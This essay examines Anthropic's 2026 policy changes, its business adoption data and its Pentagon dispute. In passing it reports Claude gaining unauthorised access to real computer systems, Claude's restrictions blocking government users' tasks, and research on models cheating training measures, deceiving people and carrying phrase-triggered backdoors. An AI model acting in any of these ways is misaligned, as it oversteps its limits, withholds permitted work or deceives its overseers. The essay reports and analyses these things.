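By early 2026, Anthropic was closer to having to keep its expensive promise. On 10 February, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the entire policy that contained the promise.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments are fairly modest. It will keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. The industry recommendations include the harder measures, such as security good enough to stop governments from stealing a model, which Anthropic does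 not promise to take alone.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the policy's starting point, from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless to weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

The new promises are easier to check than the old ones in some respects. Roadmap goals have dates, so anyone can see when Anthropic misses one. One goal was to find ways around its own weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its "bug bounty", which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. However, Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result. It also describes these goals as "not hard commitments", so the only consequence of missing one would be some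 embarrassment.

Risk Reports could be more revealing, because Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. An outside organisation will check each year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if the report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A review that the Trust requests can be private.

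### When Anthropic must still delay

In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, only two duties in Appendix A can still require a delay. Both depend on what competitors are doing, and both apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

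If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. For example, if it is three months ahead but needs five months to make its case, it can go ahead before the three months are up, with the case unfinished.

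If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make the same strong argument, Anthropic must delay until it is at least as careful as they are. This duty no longer applies if even one of them is careless.

If one competitor has a safeguard that would significantly improve on Anthropic's, and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it. It does not necessarily have to delay anything.

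This does not cover the position a challenger is most likely to be in, which is behind or level with several rivals, at least one of them careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case. It says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover.

The first two scenarios in Appendix A make some sense. In the first, Anthropic would use its lead for safety, which fits the race model by Armstrong et al., where a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. In the second, Anthropic offers to cooperate with anyone who cooperates. But if two evenly matched developers both adopted Appendix A, they could both be careful or both be careless without breaking it, because neither would have to be careful first.

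Anthropic's promise to delay, in Appendix A of its policy, is a strange one for a company that wants to win business by being more careful than its rivals. Unless Anthropic is clearly ahead, it must delay only when its rivals are careful too, when buyers can find a careful developer elsewhere. That duty disappears when a rival is careless, which is when Anthropic's caution would be most distinctive. If Anthropic had adopted Appendix A in 2023, when it was behind and no model was close to "highly capable", the appendix would have given customers no reason to prefer Anthropic. A challenger that copied the policy today would have to rely on the unconditional parts, such as the ASL-3 protections and the Risk Reports, to set itself apart.

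Anthropic also judges which scenario it is in, but admits that it will often lack the information to tell because competitors don't publish the abilities of models they are still training. Both duties to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so uncertainty generally leaves Anthropic free to continue. Under Version 2.0, uncertainty about a model's abilities restricted Anthropic instead.

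### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the argument goes, the careless ones set the pace of development and the others can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

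Anthropic also gives other reasons. Its tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and even a long laboratory trial on biological risks gave ambiguous results. The US government had lost interest in safety rules. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at its higher safety levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, has concluded that nobody can currently secure a model against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined these levels loosely enough to pass, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

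Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, adds that the old policy pressured staff not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could force Anthropic to stop training. He felt this pressure, though he does not think the company gave in to it. He also argues that nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose the right commitments, and that a rigid promise can keep safety staff busy with the wrong work.

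In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that admitting the change openly was better than quietly breaking the policy later. But he objects that many people had relied on the promise when making important decisions, and that Anthropic had benefited from letting them. When a critic had earlier called the pause conditions unclear, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the critic obviously had not read the policy, and quoted the relevant sentence in bold. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

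The defence is that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Hubinger says he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. The text supports this defence, but the right to revise came with expectations about how Anthropic would use it.

In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental and mentioned a substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency. Dropping the duty to pause was a substantial loosening, but Anthropic did not claim an emergency. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports version 3.0 but concedes that the company's early wording and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, which Thomas calls poor judgement.

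Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive. They think that if Anthropic could not meet its own standard, it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option. They did not think much was lost, because they had never thought a pause likely, and they value the extra information in the Risk Reports. But they worry that Anthropic still assesses itself and that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

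Part of the disagreement is about what a pause would achieve. Williams and Freund think it would have been a believable sign of danger and might have moved governments to act. Karnofsky thinks that, without clear evidence of danger, a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. Nobody has tried it, so there is little evidence either way.

Anthropic may well have been right to change the policy, and Mowshowitz may still be right about the damage this did. Habryka takes roughly this position. He thinks the old policy was unworkable, and that people should hold Anthropic to account for having promised it. The promise was believable enough to be useful, but Anthropic withdrew it before keeping it required much sacrifice. Outsiders now have good reason to read the company's commitments as statements of what it currently intends, which is a problem for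 a company that sells trust.

### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic has since paused some work, though no rule required it to. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks after incidents it disclosed in July. It also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

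On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay to training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the public release, with limits on employees' use. Amodei said the delay could be extended if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to work such as security and alignment.

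An action like this is more convincing than a promise because the company gives something up immediately. But it is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have been reacting to something else, such as that weekend's rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. If announcing a delay does raise the share price, a careless company could profit from announcing one too, and outsiders would learn little from the announcement. The lost sales and the transfer of staff are better evidence, though outsiders cannot easily measure either.

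Anthropic has made some of this easier to check. Johnson reports that the company has now brought in the outside evaluators that Amodei promised in September, including the testing organisation METR. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days.

In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is probably too short to settle whether he was wrong. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not.

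### Who could stop the company changing its mind

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The policy is therefore only as firm as the people who control the board. In its prospectus, Anthropic divides that control between several classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
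| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mostly business partners | Almost none |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |

Classes T, F and E carry no right to profits. This arrangement protects well against outside investors, because even someone who bought every share on the stock market could not outvote the founders or choose most of the board. Investors who wanted Anthropic to skip a test could complain or sell their shares, but they could not replace the management.

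The arrangement does much less to bind the founders. Their 50.1% protects them equally well whether they want to keep an expensive promise or drop it. The arrangement should make the company's promises more believable to outsiders who trust the founders, but it gives nobody else a reason to trust the founders.

The remaining check is the Trust, which is powerful in principle because it can remove most of the directors. But it cannot veto changes to the policy, and removing directors is a drastic response to, say, a test that finished three weeks late. Mowshowitz sees little reason to have much confidence in the Trust, given who is on it and what Anthropic has done so far. The board had to consult the Trust about version 3.0 of the policy, which still dropped the duty to pause. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees agreed, objected or had little to say.

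The trustees may well have agreed with dropping the pause. Independent trustees and founders' shares protect against people who would sacrifice the mission for profit, but Anthropic argued that keeping the pause would harm the mission. Trustees who care only about safety could find that convincing, and so could the trustees of any developer that fears falling behind.

Under Version 3, if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models are already dangerous, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. But Anthropic decides when that argument has played a major role. Risk Reports also come out every few months rather than with each new model, so the Trust may be voting on a model that customers are already using.

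## Selling safety to businesses

Businesses have better reasons than most customers to pay for product safety, and many employ people to check suppliers. How much a safety reputation helps a developer sell to businesses depends on the stage of the purchase.

### How a company chooses an AI supplier

If a bank wants a model to draft replies to customers' letters, its security team will first ask where the letters will go, who can read them and how long the supplier will keep them. A certificate from an outside auditor can reduce how much the supplier has to explain. Anthropic, for example, is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for how organisations govern their AI.

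The bank's lawyers then check whether the arrangement complies with privacy law and the bank's own promises. Even a careful supplier can fail this check. If it stores the bank's data, the bank may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

Staff then run a trial, giving several models the same letters and comparing the drafts. They check quality, cost and how often a model invents a fee or obeys an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a letter. The contract sets the price, who pays when something goes wrong and whether the supplier can change its terms. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, advises buyers to write explicit duties on AI, data and safety into the contract.

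In the security and legal reviews, safety is mostly pass or fail. A supplier that fails is rejected however good its model is, and passing by a wide margin earns no extra credit. This helps a challenger only if the leader fails, in which case the challenger can win with a weaker model that can still do the job. In the trial, the bank weighs safety against everything else, so a slightly safer model can lose to a much more accurate one. If two suppliers pass every stage, the bank can use each one's offer to negotiate a lower price from the other.

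Employees often start using an AI tool before their company's security team has reviewed it. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimate that 27% of company spending on AI applications starts with individual employees adopting a tool, compared with 7% for traditional software. The figure may be close to 40% if it includes employees who pay with their own cards. By the time the security team hears about the tool, hundreds of people may depend on it, which makes it much harder to block. Forrester adds that a company's existing software suppliers can switch to a new model overnight, so the company may end up using Claude without ever having assessed Anthropic.

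### What Anthropic tells customers

Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI* is a safety information sheet for business customers from the period of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of it describes research on dangers that could become catastrophic in stronger models. It explains that models can cheat on the measures used to train them, deceive people to reach their goals, and behave normally until a particular phrase triggers hidden instructions. It also describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and states that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at ASL-2.

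The company then promises "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". These are benefits of product safety, and the research only partly supports them. Showing that a model can hide malicious instructions is useful, but it does not show that Claude has none. Likewise, an ASL-2 rating gives the bank no information about invented fees. The most relevant claim for a buyer is that Claude resists "jailbreaks", or attempts to get round its safeguards, better than other leading models. To support this claim, Anthropic cites outside research, including a public safety leaderboard.

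Three customers give examples in the sheet:

- GitLab, which makes software for programmers, found in its evaluation that Claude stood out for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". It also praised Claude's accurate code.
- nCino, which makes software for banks, asked about trust and security policies early on and thought Anthropic was ahead. Its executive added that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance had "blown our minds".
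- DoorDash, a delivery company, built a customer service system in eight weeks. It valued Claude's ability to limit invented answers, hidden instructions and abusive language.

GitLab's comment is the most interesting for a trailing developer because it comes from a January 2024 post, before Anthropic had released the models that made it a leader. But Anthropic chose all three customers, so their comments show only that such buyers exist. The customers were also talking mainly about product safety, as Amodei apparently was when he told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability".

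### What buyers say in surveys

The survey result most favourable to a safety strategy comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. In its 2024 survey, quoted in Willison (2024), 46% of organisations gave "security and safety considerations" as a reason for moving to a new model, more than gave price (44%), performance (42%) or new capabilities (41%).

These percentages add up to 173%, so respondents could choose several reasons, and the first was barely ahead of the others. The wording also groups respondents worried only about hackers with those worried about biological weapons, and the first group is probably much larger. In the same report, Menlo wrote that some companies switched from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet became the best model available.

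Later surveys give safety a smaller role:

| Survey | Respondents | Investor's interest | Explanation for Anthropic's growth | Safety or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at startups and large companies | Invests in Anthropic | Better models, especially for coding | Not among the main reasons reported |
| Menlo Ventures, November 2025 | 495 US decision-makers | Invests in Anthropic | Coding | Not among the main reasons reported |
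| Andreessen Horowitz, January 2026 | 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Invests in OpenAI | Rapid gains in capability | Data security and general trust in suppliers |

In the July survey, Menlo Ventures (2025) found that builders prioritized performance and kept choosing the strongest models over cheaper ones. Only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. This low rate of switching makes it harder for a challenger to win customers, but helps it keep the ones it has.

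*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) describes the Andreessen Horowitz survey, which shows how vague "trust" can be. About 65% of companies preferred products from established suppliers where these were available, partly out of trust. This preference mainly helps companies like Microsoft. About 80% were comfortable getting models directly from developers, up from about 40% in March 2024, but this rise in trust covers both OpenAI and Anthropic and gives neither an obvious advantage.

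Trust can also mean confidence that a supplier will not become a competitor. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) describes executives who fear that AI companies will learn their trade secrets and build rival products. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not address this fear. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

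### How much of the market Anthropic won

Menlo's estimates of company spending on language models, the best known of their kind, put Anthropic's share at 12% in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 34% and then 27% over the same years.

Menlo estimated spending by asking respondents how much of their AI work went to each model, weighting the answers by company size, and comparing them with published financial figures. The estimates cover models that companies build into their own software and systems. The July 2025 figures, 32% for Anthropic and 25% for OpenAI, measure usage, not spending, so they can't be compared directly with these estimates.

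Menlo profits if other investors think Anthropic is winning. Wang and colleagues have the opposite interest, and their survey put OpenAI ahead. It found that 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, and that OpenAI received about 56% of spending. However, the survey covered only executives at large companies, so it left out coding startups, which are some of Anthropic's heaviest users. Differences in who answered could explain much of the gap between the two rankings, even if both investors reported honestly. Their agreement that Anthropic was growing quickly because of its models is more persuasive than either ranking.

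A more independent measure comes from Ramp, a company that handles card and bill payments for American businesses. It counts how many of its customers pay each developer:

| Month | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| July 2026 | nearly 44% | nearly 40% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April, as Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported. The October figures are in Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

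Payments are better evidence than survey answers, but Ramp's index has its own gaps. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the sample at more than 85,000 US businesses. The sample leans towards technology companies and misses many of the largest firms. The index may also miss purchases of Claude made through Amazon, because the buyer pays Amazon. The Decoder notes that the index shows which companies pay but not how much, so a $20 subscription counts the same as a $10 million contract. This matters a lot because, by Kharazian's estimate, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

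One developer can gain business customers without the other losing them. In January 2026, 16% of businesses paid both, twice as many as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026).

### Did safety cause the growth?

Anthropic sold poorly to businesses on Ramp while it was behind, which suggests that safety was not its main attraction. VentureBeat reports that fewer than 1% of these businesses paid Anthropic in mid-2023, and the share was still only about 4% in January 2025. By then the company had published its Responsible Scaling Policy and spent years talking about safety. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* records a jump to 7% in March 2025, the month after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code.

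Menlo's 12% figure for 2023 is more encouraging for a trailing developer. Anthropic was still a small company without the best model, so something else must have attracted those buyers. It may have been safety, and larger companies are more likely to have security teams that care about it. The buyers may also have wanted a second supplier.

Anthropic's share on Ramp grew fastest between January and April 2026, rising by about 15 percentage points. In February, Anthropic refused to agree that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose, ran a Super Bowl advertising campaign promising to keep Claude free of advertisements, and dropped its duty to pause. The first two may have strengthened its reputation for trustworthiness, and the third may have weakened it. Anthropic also released a stronger model that month, so the adoption figures don't show how much each event affected growth.

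Coding ability explains more of the evidence than any other factor. Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic had 54% of the market for coding models in 2025, compared with 21% for OpenAI, and they date the breakthrough to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending on Ramp that Kharazian could assign to a department.

A good test is whether customers leave when a rival's coding improves. Something like this test took place in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's growth slowed. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's. OpenAI also grew faster on Ramp for a time, but Anthropic's share did not fall. Its customers either valued something besides having the best model or found it inconvenient to switch.

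The second possibility has some support. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that companies have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software, and that replacing the model does not easily undo this integration. Ramp, however, calls the cost of switching to OpenAI's coding tool minimal. Both could be right about different customers, since a programmer can change tools in an afternoon, while a large company may need months to repeat its reviews.

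Low prices are a poor explanation for Anthropic's growth. Fable 5, its strongest generally available model when it came out in June 2026, cost $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $50 per million output tokens. In May, Ramp's economist thought that OpenAI's tool did the same coding tasks more cheaply. Anthropic's growth despite its prices suggests that customers thought they were getting something extra, though that could have been better code rather than safety.

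Anthropic also sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a company can often buy Claude from a supplier that its lawyers approved years ago. One could measure how much this matters by comparing Claude use among a cloud service's customers before and after Claude becomes available there. Growth in use among customers of other clouds over the same period would show how much of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

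Anthropic's early focus on business customers probably helped too, but it cannot have been enough on its own. Cohere, a Canadian developer, also sells mainly to businesses, but in Menlo's 2025 estimates it shared 12% of the market with Meta, Mistral and many smaller developers.

If buyers chose Anthropic for product safety, it should do best where a mistake would embarrass them most, such as in customer support. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI dominated customer support, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. This counts against the safety explanation, though many companies set up their customer support systems when OpenAI had little competition.

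New spending would allow a fairer comparison. Customer service teams' share of the spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. If Anthropic won an unusually large part of that money with prices and quality similar to its competitors', the case for a safety premium would be much stronger. Kharazian expects these teams to favour fast, cheap models, which would make it harder to charge extra for safety.

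Safety work may also have helped Anthropic by making its models better. A model that follows instructions closely and does not hide its mistakes is more useful for programming. If so, the research paid off commercially, but any developer with an equally good model could get the same benefit without a reputation for safety.

The evidence suggests that coding ability caused most of the growth. Safety probably helped Anthropic pass some reviews and win some close decisions, particularly at banks and other regulated companies, but the surveys and payment data do not show how many.

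### A safeguard that customers rejected

In June 2026, Anthropic unintentionally tested how much its customers would put up with for the sake of safety. It released Fable 5 along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards removed for approved users. Under the original terms, Anthropic would keep everything customers sent to these models, and every answer, for at least 30 days. Customers with "zero data retention" contracts could keep that protection only by using older models.

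Anthropic wanted the data so that it could catch serious misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack can split the work across many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless, and a system that deletes each conversation immediately can't detect the pattern. Anthropic promised not to train its models on the data.

Many customers hated the rule. A consultant whose firm works closely with Anthropic told Forlini that companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its own use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because storing the data would break privacy rules. On 19 August, OpenAI reminded businesses that it still offered zero data retention.

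Ramp's economist thought the rule had lost Anthropic business. He blamed Fable 5's price and the data requirements for what he called disappointing adoption, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*.

Less than three months after introducing the rule, Anthropic announced a replacement designed with more than 100 customers. Companies can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still look for patterns of misuse, but they send warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that the option for companies to keep prompts and responses on their own servers became available in November.

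This compromise seems sensible, but if a customer's own employee is misusing the model, the warning goes to a company that may prefer to keep the matter quiet. Anthropic also gave eligible customers zero data retention until the replacement was ready, which left them without monitoring that it had called necessary. It may have reasoned that a large bank is unlikely to build a biological weapon, though it had also said that some misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers.

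In this episode, the two kinds of safety conflicted directly. Buyers wanted privacy, which is part of product safety, while Anthropic wanted to protect everyone else from misuse of its models. Regulated companies may have cared about misuse too, since many could not legally accept the rule. Still, a safeguard that mostly protects people other than the buyer became a reason to buy from a competitor. Anthropic does not charge for the replacement, so it earns no direct premium from it.

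### Measuring what safety is worth

A conjoint study could estimate how much buyers would pay for safety more precisely than these surveys can. Researchers repeatedly ask buyers to choose between two imaginary products that differ in several ways at once, then use those choices to estimate how much each feature is worth to them.

For example, a buyer might choose between two coding assistants of equal quality. One costs $32 per employee a month and comes from a developer whose safeguards against biological weapons have passed an outside audit. The other costs $30, and its developer has had no such audit. If buyers split evenly between them, the audit is worth about $2 per employee a month to a typical buyer. Other pairs would vary the risk of data leaks, so that researchers could price each kind of safety separately. These prices would correspond to the values of θ in the buyer formula.

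People may say they would pay more than they actually would, and the person answering may not control the budget. Real sales would be better evidence. Anthropic could tell a random half of its potential customers about its work on catastrophic risks and tell the rest only about product safety. If the first group bought more or accepted higher prices, the difference would directly measure how much that part of Anthropic's reputation earns.

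The new data storage option offers another chance to measure the value of privacy. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases, so it could compare spending by customers who got it early with spending by those still waiting. The comparison would be misleading if the most eager buyers got the option first.

### What the prospectus admits

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if customers choose the company for its "safety-focused positioning," a single incident could hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt other developers.

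This warning does not confirm that safety sells, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed investors. Leaving out a real risk can be expensive, while including an unlikely one does little harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Nor does the warning show how many customers chose Anthropic for safety or whether any of them paid more.

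A company's safety reputation can also lose it customers even if it never brought in extra revenue. Suppose 1,000 customers choose Claude for its coding and pay what they would have paid OpenAI. Claude then causes a serious data leak. Newspapers give the leak more attention because Anthropic is known for being careful, and the extra coverage drives 50 customers away.

Losing a few of the largest customers could do a lot of damage. Sacra, drawing on the prospectus, reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 and together provided 74% of revenue. The five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

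Anthropic also estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of revenue over those nine months. Not all of them were dangerous, but enforcing the rules means turning away some paying customers.

A developer's limits on how customers use its models can also worry buyers. Nolan reports that Anthropic believes its dispute with the Pentagon might cause "significant reputational harm" even if it wins in court. Some customers may delay buying, decide against it or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Even a company that admires Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon may wonder what happens to its supply if the government punishes Anthropic.

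The warning about incidents has already been partly tested. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Nearly 44% of businesses on Ramp were Anthropic customers that month, and 44.8% were in October, so there was no obvious rush to leave. But these figures would still include a business that had moved most of its work to OpenAI and kept one Claude subscription.

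## Selling to governments while keeping limits on use

Governments have most of the same reasons as banks to want a careful supplier, and choosing badly can have worse consequences. An intelligence agency cannot let a model leak the reports it summarises. A wrong answer can deprive a veteran of a pension or send a patrol to the wrong village, and officials may have to explain the mistake to a legislature or a court. Procurement rules also require suppliers to pass long security checks before agencies can use their products, so a supplier that has passed is hard to replace.

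Unlike most private buyers, a government has a good reason to pay for safeguards against catastrophic risks, because it is responsible for protecting the public. But the department buying a model is rarely the one that plans for pandemics, and a defence ministry mostly wants models for defence work.

### Anthropic's government business before 2026

Anthropic did well at the security checks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the company's later lawsuit, records these steps:

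| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US intelligence and defence agencies start using Claude |
| March 2025 | The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners |
| June 2025 | Claude gets the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified government data |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
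| August 2025 | Anthropic agrees to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government |

Anthropic also received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The $200 million contract alone does not show how much Anthropic earned from defence, because that figure was a maximum and contractors such as Palantir also built Claude into their own military software.

Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. Military users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken them.

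It is hard to say how much a reputation for caution helped win this business. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" while threatening the company, which suggests that the model's quality mattered a great deal.

### The refusal

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

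Anthropic had different reasons for each limit. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, which is largely a claim about product safety and might stop being true as models improve. On surveillance, it worried partly that Claude might collect more than the user intended, and partly that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, a problem that a more capable model would make worse.

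The dispute then moved quickly:

- **9 January 2026:** Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
- **24 February:** Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.
- **26 February:** Amodei refused publicly, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access.
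- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security cut off access to Claude within days. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

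OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater". By September, about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael told reporters that military users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, faster than both. He had led the fight against Anthropic, so he had an interest in saying the move was going well.

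### The government's reasons

The president called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", but the Pentagon had more serious arguments too.

The most important objection is that governments should decide how their armies use AI, because voters can remove a government that uses its army badly but not Anthropic's chief executive. According to Michael, Anthropic said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles would understandably not want to make that call.

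The Pentagon also worried that Claude might not work when it was needed. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. In one case, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

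After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's use in the operation. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might one day disable its software. Anthropic said he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier the military depends on creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

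Some of these fears were overstated. Anthropic could not change or switch off a model after delivering it, and the Pentagon could test each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded in court that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

The remaining arguments made a reasonable case for buying from someone else, but they were weak support for Hegseth's announcement, which would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements.

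### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and each led to its own case:

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the government must fear | Sabotage or similar subversion | Manipulation, which two of three judges held needs no bad motive |
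| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge overturned the designation on 27 August 2026 | Panel upheld the designation on 25 September 2026 |

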